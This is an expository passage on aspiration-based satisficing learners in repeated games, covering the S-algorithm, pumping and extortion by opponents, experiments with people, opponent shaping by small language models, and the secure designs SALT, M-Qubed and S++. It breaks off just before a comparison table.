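In 2008 Crandall and Goodrich also tested the S-algorithm in several two-player games with payoffs of at most 100. All players had λ = 0.99, and their initial aspirations were either the highest payoff they could get or a random value between that and their maximin payoff. Each of the 50 trials lasted 200,000 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 10,000. The benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, an efficient compromise that maximizes the product of the two players' gains.

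| Game | Benchmark payoffs | Starting at the highest payoff | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 86, 86 | reached | reached |
| Stag Hunt | 100, 100 | reached | reached |
| Shapley's game | 50, 50 | 33, 33 | 33, 33 |
| Preclusion game | 100, 100 | reached in 47 of 50 trials | usually missed |
| Security game | 100, 75 | missed | sometimes reached |

In Chicken, two players who both give way get 86 each. If only one gives way, it gets 57 and the other gets 100. If neither does, both get 29. When S-algorithm players played each other, both learned to give way, because a player getting 57 never stayed satisfied for long. Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and Exp3 usually settled on the unequal outcome.

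In the Stag Hunt, two ambitious players got 100 each, but an ambitious player with a cautious partner lost 125. Players using the other three rules learned to play safe and got 50 each. The S-algorithm players reached 100 because their aspirations started at 100 and no other outcome satisfied them both. If they choose at random, their aspirations take about 40 rounds to fall from 100 to 75, and in each round they have a one-in-four chance of both being ambitious.

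Shapley's game has no fixed pair of actions that gives both players a good payoff. Each player has three actions, and in every outcome either one player gets 100 and the other 0, or both get 0. When two S-algorithm players meet, the winner of a round repeats its action and the loser draws again. Two-thirds of rounds therefore have a winner, and each player averages 33. They could average 50 by taking turns, but an S-algorithm player can only settle on a single action. Q-learning and Exp3 did average 50, because their players took turns exploiting each other for long stretches. Crandall and Goodrich still count the S-algorithm as efficient here, but only because they compare outcomes with fixed combinations of actions and not with taking turns.

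In the preclusion game, players have to find the best outcome early, before a cycle shuts it out. The payoffs are these:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 91 | 91, 15 | 91, 0 |
| B | 15, 91 | 100, 100 | 45, 91 |
| C | 91, 45 | 91, 30 | 30, 91 |

Once both aspirations have dropped below 91, a payoff of 91 satisfies either player, and every outcome except B, b satisfies exactly one of them. Suppose the row player is satisfied playing C. The column player keeps drawing actions until it draws c and gets 91. The row player is now dissatisfied and keeps drawing until it draws A, the column player then does the same until it draws a, and the row player returns to C. One player is always satisfied and repeating an action other than B or b, so they never reach B, b.

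If players whose aspirations start at 100 choose actions at random, they have about 27 rounds before their aspirations fall below 91. Their chance of playing B, b is one in nine in each round, so they should miss it about 4% of the time. In the simulation they missed it in three of 50 trials, or 6%. With λ = 0.999 they would have about 270 rounds and would almost never miss it.

In the security game, more patience doesn't help:

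| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88, 50 | 88, 25 |
| B | 25, 100 | 100, 75 |

The benchmark outcome is B, b, but action A guarantees the row player 88. If both players start with aspirations of 100 and choose actions at random, the row player's aspiration falls to 88 after about 66 rounds, while the column player's takes about 109 rounds to fall to 75. B, b can't satisfy both players until then, and by that time the row player has usually tried A, found that 88 is enough and stopped searching. This leaves the column player with at most 50. Raising λ for both players lengthens both periods by the same factor, so the row player still settles first. Random starting aspirations lead to B, b when the column player's is low enough and the row player's is high.

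Crandall and Goodrich proved that every two-player game has some combination of aspirations that would lead S-algorithm players to a nearly efficient outcome. Most larger games do too. Among randomly generated three-player, two-action games, 2.6% had no such combination when there were only two different payoff values, and 0.4% when there were ten. Finding such a combination is harder, since each player chooses its own starting aspiration without knowing the other players' payoffs.

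Starting with aspirations at the highest payoff was still a good general policy. In 50 random games with two players and five actions, S-algorithm players who started this way settled within about 100 rounds, and their average payoffs were only slightly below the benchmark. Players using the other three rules were still changing their behavior after 15,000 rounds. S-algorithm players who started with random aspirations earned clearly less.

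### Starting out of step

A player who knows only its own actions and payoffs does not know its highest payoff in advance. In further tests, Crandall and Goodrich had the players choose at random for a while and then set their starting aspirations just above the highest payoff they had seen. Each player drew its own trial period, which with three actions could last from 9 to 180 rounds, so the players did not start lowering their aspirations at the same time. The value of λ varied from 0.95 to 0.99.

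The average payoff in the group project was only about 0.85 with three players and three actions. The reason is a condition that Stimpson and Goodrich state in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining*: S-algorithm players are likely to reach full cooperation if their starting aspirations are high and similar.

Suppose k = 0.5 and there are three players with two units each. Two players' aspirations have already fallen to 0.6 when the third starts with an aspiration of 1.1. If the first two contribute everything and the third contributes only one unit, the payoffs are 0.67, 0.67 and 1.17. This satisfies all three, so they keep making the same contributions permanently and average 0.83. If the first two had still aspired to 0.9, they would have kept searching. The player that starts last earns the most, although it has not planned to exploit anyone.

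The S-algorithm had succeeded in the Stag Hunt, but in the same tests its payoffs there fell well short of the benchmark. A player who starts early, while its partner is still choosing at random, averages a payoff of only 25. Its aspiration soon drops below 50, and from then on the safe action always satisfies it. The partner can then get no more than 50, however high its initial aspiration.

Trembles give players another chance after a bad start. Crandall and Goodrich (2004) tested a version in which a satisfied player occasionally raises its aspiration to just above the highest payoff it has seen. With λ = 0.99 and a tremble probability of 0.001, two players with four actions in the group project settled on full cooperation 86.6% of the time, on one of two similar efficient outcomes 8.4% of the time, and on an inefficient outcome the remaining 5%. In a game where each player preferred a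 different meeting place, they split their time equally between the two places. A later version, the S-algorithm with learned trembles, also learns which aspirations are worth returning to.

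## How opponents exploit aspiration-based learners

An opponent that follows a different rule may try to exploit an aspiration-based learner, whereas two aspiration-based learners don't try to exploit each other. How much harm the opponent can do depends on what it knows and what it wants, but the simplest harmful opponent needs no skill.

### Opponents who always defect

Against a permanent defector, a win-stay, lose-shift player averages 0.5 a round forever, while an S-algorithm player eventually settles on defection and gets its maximin payoff of 1. How much the S-algorithm player loses before then depends on λ.

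Suppose two players have cooperated for a long time, so the S-algorithm player's aspiration is 3, and its partner then starts defecting in every round. Payoffs of 0 and 1 both fall short, so the player draws its actions at random and averages 0.5. After t rounds its expected aspiration is

0.5 + 2.5λᵗ.

This reaches 1 when λᵗ = 0.2, which takes about 160 rounds if λ = 0.99 and 1,609 rounds if λ = 0.999. The player then settles on defection the next time it draws that action. Until then it loses half a point a round compared with defecting throughout, or about 80 points if λ = 0.99 and 800 if λ = 0.999. In a match of 1,000 rounds, a player with λ = 0.999 would do no better than win-stay, lose-shift.

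The defector doesn't gain from this either. It averages 2.5 while the learner chooses at random and 1 afterwards, whereas steady cooperation would have earned it 3.

With more than two actions, the learner can also settle on the wrong one. In the group project described earlier, suppose two players have ten units each, k = 0.6, and the partner never contributes. Contributing nothing then pays 0, and each unit contributed costs 0.025. Once the learner's aspiration drops below 0, contributing nothing satisfies it, but if the aspiration reaches −0.025 before the learner has drawn that action, contributing one unit satisfies it too. Stimpson and Goodrich proved that the learner finds the best action with a probability of at least

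1 − (M/(M + 1))ᵀ, where T = log((M − 1)/M) / log λ − 1

and M is the number of units. For M = 10, this guarantees nearly 60% at λ = 0.99 and more than 99.99% at λ = 0.999. A near miss is also cheap, since a learner stuck on one unit loses a tenth of what it would lose by contributing all ten.

Stimpson and Goodrich thought that even a clever opponent would have trouble exploiting such a learner. If the opponent defects from the start, the learner ends up defecting. If the opponent cooperates first and defects later, the learner's aspiration falls until it defects too. They conceded that a coalition of clever opponents could manipulate the learner. Their argument covers opponents who change strategy once, but a single opponent can do so repeatedly.

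### Pumping

Crandall and Goodrich illustrate pumping with a zero-sum game, in which the opponent loses whatever the learner gains. The learner chooses the row, and the table shows the learner's payoffs.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −9 |
| B | 3 | 2 |

Action B guarantees the learner its maximin payoff of 2. The opponent can see the learner's aspiration and next action.

1. It waits until the learner's aspiration is below 2 and the learner is playing B. Any payoff from B now satisfies the learner.
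2. It plays a. The learner gets 3 a round, and its aspiration climbs above 2.
3. It switches to b. B now pays only 2, which is no longer enough, so the learner starts drawing at random.
4. When the learner draws A, it gets −9. This pulls its aspiration back below 2, and B satisfies it again the next time it draws it.

The opponent has to give back most of what it takes. When the aspiration is close to 2, a payoff of −9 lowers it by 11 × (1 − λ), while each payoff of 3 raises it by about 1 × (1 − λ). So after each −9, which leaves the learner 11 points below its maximin payoff, the opponent has to give it one point above maximin per round for nearly 11 rounds before attacking again. The opponent profits because a payoff of 3 exceeds the aspiration by slightly more than 1 while the aspiration is below 2, so the aspiration recovers slightly faster than the learner's losses do.

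### Average payoff equals average aspiration

The same reasoning applies to any game and any opponent. The update rule can be written as

new aspiration − old aspiration = (1 − λ) × (payoff − old aspiration).

Adding this up over n rounds cancels all the aspirations on the left except the first and the last. Dividing by (1 − λ)n then gives

average payoff − average aspiration = (final aspiration − initial aspiration) / ((1 − λ)n).

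Aspirations stay within a fixed range, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero as n grows. In the long run, the learner's average payoff equals its average aspiration.

An opponent can therefore keep the learner's average payoff below its maximin payoff only by keeping the learner's average aspiration below that level too. But when the aspiration is that low, the learner is satisfied as soon as it draws the safe action, so the opponent has only a few rounds to lower the aspiration. A high λ also makes each reduction small. If the opponent follows the four steps above, the learner averages about 1.87 a round at λ = 0.99 and 1.98 at λ = 0.999. Crandall and Goodrich's simulations likewise show average payoffs approaching 2 as λ approaches 1.

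In the running game, pumping can push an S-algorithm player only a few hundredths of a point below its maximin payoff at λ = 0.99. Pumping on a larger scale backfires. To raise a defecting learner's aspiration from 1 to 3, the opponent has to cooperate for about 110 rounds, getting 0 each time while the learner gets 4. It can then defect for 160 rounds before the learner's aspiration is back at 1. Over the cycle, the learner averages 1.9 per round and the opponent 1.5.

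### Settling on a worse action

Slow updating doesn't solve the problem in every game. Crandall and Goodrich's second example adds a third action:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| A | −9 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1.8 | 1 |

B still guarantees 2. But if the learner's aspiration drops to 1.8 and the learner draws C while the opponent plays a, it is satisfied with the payoff of 1.8. The opponent can then stop pumping and play a forever. The learner never finds out that B would yield 3 against a.

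At λ = 0.99, two payoffs of −9 are enough to lower the aspiration from 2 to about 1.78. After the first, the learner has an even chance of drawing A again before B, and after the second, an even chance of drawing C before B. So about one pumping cycle in four ends with the learner stuck on C. At λ = 0.999, the learner would have to draw A about 18 times without drawing B, so the chance of getting stuck is only a few in a million per cycle. But an opponent that keeps pumping will eventually succeed at any λ below 1. The S-algorithm therefore cannot guarantee security in every game, which is why Crandall and Goodrich later designed a repaired version.

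These examples assume an opponent that can see the learner's aspiration and next move. Crandall and Goodrich also tested the learning algorithm WoLF-PHC, which could see neither. In the three-action game, WoLF-PHC learned to keep an S-algorithm player with λ = 0.99 below its maximin payoff. The S-algorithm player never settled on one action because WoLF-PHC kept mixing a and b.

An opponent that mixes its actions can pump the learner's aspiration without planning to. Whenever the opponent plays a against B, the learner gets 3 and its aspiration rises. When the opponent later plays b against B, the payoff of 2 falls short of that aspiration, and the learner may try A at the wrong moment. With λ = 0.999, the learner earned more than its maximin payoff against WoLF-PHC, although Crandall and Goodrich warn that WoLF-PHC might have succeeded there too with different settings.

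The best value of λ therefore depends on the opponent. The table compares how much the learner loses to a permanent defector in the running game, when its aspiration starts at 3, with how much it loses to the four-step pumping cycle in the first zero-sum game.

| λ | Rounds until aspiration reaches 1 against a defector | Total loss to the defector | Loss per round to pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 15 | 8 | 0.9 |
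| 0.99 | 160 | 80 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 1,609 | 800 | 0.02 |

A learner that updates ten times more slowly loses ten times as much to the defector. Slower updating also cuts the loss to pumping by a factor of about seven or eight, but that loss continues as long as the opponent keeps pumping. A learner should therefore update quickly if the game is likely to be short and the opponents crude, and slowly if the game is likely to be long and the opponent skilled.

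### Taking most of the gain

A learner can earn its maximin payoff and still get a poor deal. Suppose it cooperates in every round of the running game while its opponent defects in two-thirds of them. The learner averages 1, which is its maximin payoff, and the opponent averages 3.67. No opponent can average more than that unless the learner falls below its maximin payoff.

An S-algorithm player does not accept this split, because it doesn't keep cooperating after a payoff of 0. Suppose its aspiration is between 1 and 3 and it is cooperating. If the opponent defects once, it gains a point. The learner then chooses at random, and on average it defects once before cooperating again. In that round the opponent gets at most 1 instead of 3, so it loses a point overall from each defection, even if it can see the learner's next move. The opponent's best policy is to cooperate and get 3 a round.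 If defecting on a cooperator gave more than 5, the opponent would gain by exploiting the learner.

Other kinds of learners give up much more. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered strategies that let one player fix the relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other does. An *extortion strategy* makes the player's gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple χ of its partner's.

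Their proof uses determinants, but the running game allows a shorter one. Each player's payoff there is 1, plus 3 if the partner cooperates, minus 1 if the player itself cooperates. Suppose the extortioner cooperates with a probability of 0.6 after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. If the partner cooperates in a share q of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6q, and their average payoffs are

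- partner: 1 + 3 × 0.6q − q = 1 + 0.8q
- extortioner: 1 + 3q − 0.6q = 1 + 2.4q.

The extortioner gains three times as much as its partner for every value of q, so χ = 3. The partner cannot escape this by using a longer memory or changing its behavior quickly. It does best by cooperating every time, because it gives up 1 point each time and gets back 1.8 on average. The partner then earns 1.8 and the extortioner earns 3.4. As χ grows, the extortioner's payoff from a fully cooperative partner approaches 3.67, and the partner's payoff approaches 1.

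Press and Dyson tested extortion against a player that adjusts its strategy in small steps, each of which raises its payoff. With χ = 5 and a payoff of 5 for defecting on a cooperator, the adapting player ended up cooperating fully in every simulation, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2021) found that such players also end up cooperating fully when they learn in large steps.

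A related strategy fixes the partner's average payoff. In the running game, an opponent that cooperates two-thirds of the time after its partner cooperates and one-third of the time after its partner defects holds any partner to an average of 2. Against an S-algorithm player, it would also hold that player's average aspiration at 2. Press and Dyson point out that a player that can set its partner's payoff this way could reward any behavior it chose by slowly changing that payoff.

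### Extortion against satisficers

Aspiration-based learners respond differently to extortion because they do not adjust their play towards higher payoffs in the way Press and Dyson assumed. The next table gives long-run average payoffs in the running game, with the extortioner's first. The extortioner cooperates with the stated probability after its partner cooperates and never after a defection. The S-algorithm column assumes λ is very close to 1.

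| χ | Chance of returning cooperation | Partner always cooperates | S-algorithm partner | Win-stay, lose-shift partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.29, 2.14 | 2.43, 1.71 | 1.84, 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 3.40, 1.80 | 2.38, 1.46 | 1.92, 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 3.58, 1.26 | 2.37, 1.14 | 2.07, 1.11 |

The extortioner always earns more than its partner. But against an S-algorithm player it earns much less than the 3 a round it could get by always returning cooperation, which would make its strategy tit-for-tat. At χ = 3 the learner cooperates in only 57% of rounds, because every payoff of 0 makes it choose at random again. The learner would also earn more by always cooperating, 1.8 a round rather than 1.46.

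The extortioner also runs a risk if the learner updates faster, because a run of bad payoffs can then take the learner's aspiration below 1. Once the learner defects against a defecting extortioner, a payoff of 1 satisfies it, so it keeps defecting. The extortioner never cooperates after a defection, so both get 1 from then on.

Win-stay, lose-shift has a different weakness. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) showed that a win-stay, lose-shift player and an extortioner never cooperate in the same round in the long run. After mutual defection, the win-stay, lose-shift player cooperates but the extortioner always defects. In the running game, the extortioner's payoff against this player rises with the extortion factor χ. An extortioner that only compares values of χ will therefore raise it, even though full cooperation would give it a higher payoff.

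### Extortion against people

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. Two of the programs were extortionate. The other two were generous. They also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than their partner. The students did not know that they were playing against programs or how long the game would last.

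The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, as the theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs, at 19.2 and 20.8 cents a round compared with 23.5 and 23.7 cents. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and in 67.7% against generosity. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generosity. Refusing to cooperate reduced the students' earnings, but it reduced the extortioner's by about 2.6 times as much.

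Hilbe and colleagues argue that the students cared about fairness, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The programs gave similar financial incentives to cooperate, so incentives alone cannot easily explain the difference. But the generous programs also began by cooperating and sometimes cooperated after mutual defection, while the extortionate ones did neither. This may have made it easier for the students to discover that cooperation paid.

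In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) also concluded from experimental data that learning to raise one's own payoff cannot fully explain what people do when payoff and fairness conflict.

People do not always resist extortion successfully. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reported the opposite ranking, that extortionate strategies can do better than generous ones, in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. Chen and Fu note that people may stop punishing an extortioner if they know it is a preprogrammed computer.

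Results also vary when the extortioners are people.

- Without a bonus, extortionate players in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* earned less than generous ones. When they stood to gain an extra €10 for being competitive, extortion paid, and they did not become more cooperative when their partners held back.
- In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could have a partner replaced. Those who used this position to extort earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 cents for those who did not. Their partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.
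- D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games their attempts just destroyed cooperation.

A partner is thus more likely to give in when holding out is unlikely to change the extortioner's behavior. An S-algorithm player, however, stops cooperating after a bad payoff without considering whether this will influence anyone.

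### Strategies that do not bend

Press and Dyson considered a fixed extortioner and a partner that adapts. Chen and Fu reversed the roles and looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. They call such strategies *unbending*. An extortioner maximizes its payoff against one of them by lowering χ towards 1, where both players earn the same.

One unbending strategy for the running game always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability 2/7 after its partner defects. Against it, a fair opponent earns 3 a round, but an extortioner earns only 2.33 with χ = 2 and 2.20 with χ = 3. The unbending player also earns less against an extortioner, getting only 1.40 a round when χ = 3. Its resistance works only if the extortioner notices its own lower payoff and changes its strategy.

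Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only in games where the two players together earn less when one exploits the other than when both defect. It isn't unbending in the running game, where they earn 4 in total when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect. If the exploited player's payoff were low enough to meet the condition, win-stay, lose-shift would even earn more than the extortioner.

Chen and Fu also let both players adapt. Unbending players could still bring about fairness and cooperation, even if they learned quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending. In populations, extortion has the further problem that it does badly against itself. Two extortioners in the running game soon stop cooperating and get 1 each. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) found that within a single population extortion cannot be the end result of evolution, though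 it can help cooperation get started. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), one unbending strategy remained about equally common however greedy the extortioners were.

McAvoy and colleagues propose another form of resistance, a learning rule under which a player mainly tries to equalize the two players' payoffs when they differ a lot and to raise their total when they are similar. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of simulations. When one of them used the new rule instead, most pairs cooperated, even if both started out defecting. But a player has to know its partner's payoffs to use this rule, and the unbending strategies depend on the partner's last move, while the S-algorithm uses neither kind of information.

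### Opponents that learn to manipulate learning

Opponent shaping means training AI agents to influence how their opponents learn. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on several games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs that match the running game. One model, the naive learner, adjusted itself after every 20 rounds to raise its own payoff. The other, the shaper, did so only after 100 rounds, so its training rewarded it for the effects of its play on the naive learner's later behavior.

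Two naive learners ended up defecting and got 1 each. A shaper paired with a naive learner averaged 3.96, more than any extortion strategy could obtain, while the naive learner averaged 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply to a level that kept the naive learner cooperating, held it there, and finally reduced it gradually. The result was nearly the same when the naive learner started with a 25% chance of cooperating instead of 75%.

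An S-algorithm player could not remain in this position. For its average payoff to stay at 0.10, its average aspiration would also have to be 0.10, and with an aspiration below 1 it would keep defecting once it had tried defection. The naive learner lacks this protection. It shifts its behavior towards whatever seemed to work in recent play, and the shaper controls what seems to work. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs after training had ended, so their results do not show how long the exploitation would have lasted if the naive learner had continued to learn. They also tested only one small model.

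Vulnerability to extortion can even lead to cooperation if both sides have it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapt to their opponent within a single 100-round match. They first trained an agent against a wide range of fixed strategies, until it could work out a good reply to each during play. A second agent trained against this one learned to extort it. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative. Fixed extortioners would have ended up defecting, but these agents kept adapting.

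Weis and colleagues obtained the same cooperation in a single training process, in which agents played half their matches against other learners and half against random fixed strategies. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner, or if they were told at the start of each match whom they were facing. In both cases they didn't need to learn how to adapt during play, so an extortioner had nothing to exploit and there was no pressure towards cooperation.

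## Algorithms built to cooperate without being exploited

An opponent can raise an S-algorithm player's aspiration by giving it generous payoffs, even while the player plays its safe action. In 2008 Crandall and Goodrich proposed a version meant to fix this, the S-algorithm with learned trembles (SALT). It adds a safe mode in which payoffs no longer change the aspiration, and the player learns from experience when to use it.

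### How SALT works

Like an S-algorithm player, a SALT player knows only its own actions and payoffs.

1. It first plays at random for a while. It notes the highest payoff it sees and the worst payoff each action brings. From the worst payoffs it estimates its maximin payoff and picks its safe action.
2. It sets its aspiration slightly above the highest payoff it has seen and follows the S-algorithm.
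3. From time to time it trembles, which means that it resets its aspiration. The rounds between two trembles form an epoch, and the player records how much each epoch paid and which aspiration it began with.
4. It draws the new aspiration from two ranges, a narrow one at or just below its maximin payoff and a wide one running from its current aspiration to its highest payoff. It favors aspirations that began profitable epochs, and this preference grows stronger with experience.
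5. If the new aspiration is at or below its maximin payoff, it plays its safe action until the next tremble, whatever it earns. Otherwise it returns to the S-algorithm.

The chance of a tremble in any round is

1 / [(a + bτ)(1 + e⁻ˣ)], where x = τ × (best expected payoff − current aspiration − ε) / (highest payoff − maximin payoff).

Here τ is the number of trembles so far, a and b are constants, and ε is a small tolerance. The table applies this to the running game with a = 20, b = 1 and ε = 0.06, for a player that has learned that some aspirations lead to an average of 3.

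| Trembles so far | Chance per round with an aspiration of 1 | Chance per round with an aspiration of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 100 |
| 200 | 1 in 220 | 1 in 12,000 |

A player stuck in mutual defection therefore keeps looking for something better, while an experienced player who is cooperating rarely disturbs the arrangement.

Learned trembles also help SALT players cooperate with each other. In the security game, SALT players found the compromise of 100 and 75 that plain S-algorithm players usually missed. The row player learned to reset its aspiration to 100, and the column player to about 75. But SALT takes longer to settle than the S-algorithm. In the group project, its payoffs also fell sharply as groups grew, unless the players took much longer to commit to the aspirations that seemed best.

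### The security theorem

Crandall and Goodrich proved that SALT is secure in every repeated game, whatever the other players do. An epoch in safe mode pays at least the maximin payoff. If epochs with higher aspirations pay less, SALT eventually stops choosing those aspirations and stays in safe mode. The proof makes three assumptions:

- If an aspiration leads to an average payoff below the maximin payoff, SALT's estimate for that aspiration is also below it.
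- SALT enters safe mode at least once.
- The probability that SALT picks an aspiration whose estimate is clearly below the best one shrinks to zero.

The second assumption is easy to satisfy because SALT never stops trembling, and every tremble has some chance of leading to safe mode. The third holds if the randomness in SALT's choice of aspirations fades over time, as the design requires.

The first is harder to satisfy. SALT estimates the value of an aspiration by averaging over epochs that began near it, but the published formula gives extra weight to epochs with high payoffs. Suppose two equally long epochs began with the same aspiration and paid 1.3 and 0.5 points a round. The true average is 0.9, which is below the maximin payoff of 1 in the running game, but the formula gives (1.3² + 0.5²) / (1.3 + 0.5) = 1.08. An opponent might therefore keep SALT out of safe mode by alternating between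 generous and harsh epochs. Weighting epochs only by their length would fix this.

An opponent can also make SALT overestimate its maximin payoff, but only temporarily. If the opponent cooperates throughout the trial period, SALT estimates that defecting guarantees 4. It corrects this estimate the first time defecting yields 1. It may then estimate that cooperating guarantees 3, until cooperating yields 0. Each correction lowers the worst payoff recorded for some action, so in a game with finitely many payoffs the corrections eventually stop.

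The protection can take a long time to take effect. SALT may need many trembles to learn that giving up its higher aspirations is safer, and with the constants above, the first 100 trembles take about 7,000 rounds or more on average.

The theorem also covers only what a player can guarantee with a fixed action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a player that always shows the same side can lose every round, so its maximin payoff is 0 and the theorem guarantees it nothing more. A player that flips its coin averages 0.5 against any opponent. Crandall and Goodrich suggest that SALT could switch to Exp3 in safe mode instead of repeating one action, which would give it a stronger guarantee.

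### SALT against other learning algorithms

Crandall and Goodrich tested SALT against Q-learning, WoLF-PHC and Exp3 in 50 random games with two players and five actions each. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and they counted only the last 10,000.

SALT earned more than its opponent in each of these pairings. It also earned more against Q-learning and WoLF-PHC than those algorithms earned against copies of themselves, and only slightly less against Exp3 than Exp3 earned against itself. In random zero-sum games, where compromise gains nothing, SALT exploited Q-learning but lost slightly to both WoLF-PHC and Exp3. The latter two can learn to randomize, while SALT searches for a single action to repeat.

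Crandall and Goodrich then simulated populations in which an algorithm's share grew faster the more it earned. They started with equal shares of five algorithms, including the plain S-algorithm. The table shows the populations after 1,000 generations.

| Game | Final population |
|---|---|
| Random games | SALT 100% |
| Chicken | SALT 100% |
| Stag Hunt | SALT 90%, S-algorithm 10% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | S-algorithm 84%, SALT 16% |
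| Shapley's game | S-algorithm 98%, SALT 2% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Q-learning 100% |

The S-algorithm outperformed SALT in the prisoner's dilemma because SALT's trembles slightly lowered its payoffs. When Crandall and Goodrich left the S-algorithm out, SALT took over the whole population.

Both kinds of satisficer died out in Battle of the Sexes, where each player gets 100 if they coordinate on its favorite outcome and 75 if they coordinate on the other player's. Crandall and Goodrich don't explain why, but a satisficer whose aspiration has fallen to 75 will accept its partner's favorite outcome, so an opponent that keeps trying for its own favorite longer has an advantage.

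A few SALT players could invade a population of Q-learners, WoLF-PHC players or S-algorithm players in the random games. A lone SALT player would do slightly worse than the Exp3 players around it, so SALT players could invade a population of Exp3 players only if they met each other in at least 10.16% of their matches. This threshold implies that a SALT player gained nearly nine times as much from meeting another SALT player as it lost from meeting an Exp3 player. None of the other algorithms could invade a population of SALT players.

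### M-Qubed and its loss limit

M-Qubed, which Crandall and Goodrich first presented in 2005, has a security guarantee that covers randomized play, but it requires its own payoff table and a record of the other players' moves. It does not require their payoffs. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes a revised version.

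M-Qubed estimates the long-run value of each action, given what all players did in the previous round, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It does not compare each payoff with an aspiration, but its estimates have much the same effect as a high starting aspiration. They start at the highest possible value and fall with experience, so the algorithm keeps searching until it finds behavior that earns as much as it currently estimates.

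The security comes from a limit on total losses. M-Qubed tracks how far its total payoff has fallen short of what it could have guaranteed by randomizing. In each round, it plays its safe randomized strategy with probability

(accumulated loss / loss limit)¹⁰.

The probability that M-Qubed plays safe is 0.1% when its loss is half the limit and 35% at 90% of the limit. Once the loss reaches the limit, M-Qubed plays safe forever, so its expected total loss can exceed the limit by at most about one round's payoff. With a limit of 500 points, the average loss over 100,000 rounds is at most about 0.005 points a round.

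Pumping doesn't get around this limit, because an opponent's generosity counts towards the total and does not erase the record of earlier losses. But bad luck early on can push M-Qubed permanently into safe play with a partner who would have cooperated. The limit also protects M-Qubed only in the long run. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that had access to its probabilities, M-Qubed earned almost nothing at first and took about 3,500 rounds to reach the payoff it could have guaranteed from the start.

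Crandall and Goodrich ran tournaments with 17 algorithms, 12 games and 300,000 rounds per match. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616 on a scale from 0 to 1. The S-algorithm won in the Stag Hunt and in Chicken and came third in the prisoner's dilemma. The winner of the prisoner's dilemma averaged only 0.301, in a game where mutual defection gives 0.2 and mutual cooperation gives 0.6, because most of the opponents defected. But when successful algorithms could spread, the S-algorithm ended up with 98.6% of the population in that game. The S-algorithm did badly in random games where one player's gain was the other's loss, finishing 15th out of 16.

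*Just Add Pepper* (Crandall, 2012) extended several of these algorithms to games with many moves per round. In the test game, two players moved through a small grid towards gates, and their choice of gate amounted to a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 2 and 1. M-Qubed won against 11 other algorithms with an average of 3.70. The extended S-algorithm came fourth with 3.32, behind an always-defecting player and tit-for-tat.

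The S-algorithm player earned a full 5 with a copy of itself but only about 1.6 against Q-learning or WoLF-PHC, less than the 2 it would have got from mutual defection. Those opponents occasionally explored other moves, which could accidentally pump the S-algorithm player by leaving it dissatisfied with defecting. It then took several rounds to learn to defect again.

### S++, which chooses among strategies

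An S-algorithm player cannot take turns with its partner, threaten to punish a defection, or try to take the larger share. S++ applies the satisficing rule to whole strategies, which its designers call experts. Crandall introduced S++ in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, and *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of it against other algorithms and people.

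S++ uses a full description of the game, including the other player's payoffs, to build its list of experts. Some experts propose a division of the gains and punish the other player for departing from it, while others make the same proposals without punishing. The list also includes the maximin strategy and a simple learning algorithm. S++ then repeats four steps.

1. It works out the highest payoff each expert could be expected to earn and sets aside any expert that could not meet its current aspiration.
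2. It picks one of the remaining experts by the satisficing rule.
3. It follows this expert for m rounds.
4. It updates its aspiration to λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff over those rounds. This has the same effect as applying the S-algorithm's update m times with that average payoff.

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 in the running example. The algorithm then excludes an expert that could earn only 1, but it can still choose one that proposes mutual cooperation and could earn 3. If the partner keeps defecting, the aspiration falls and the algorithm can again choose the more cautious experts.

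Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across the 144 types of two-player, two-action game that differ in how the players rank the outcomes. They used six measures of success and matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. This table shows the ranks of some of the algorithms over all measures and match lengths.

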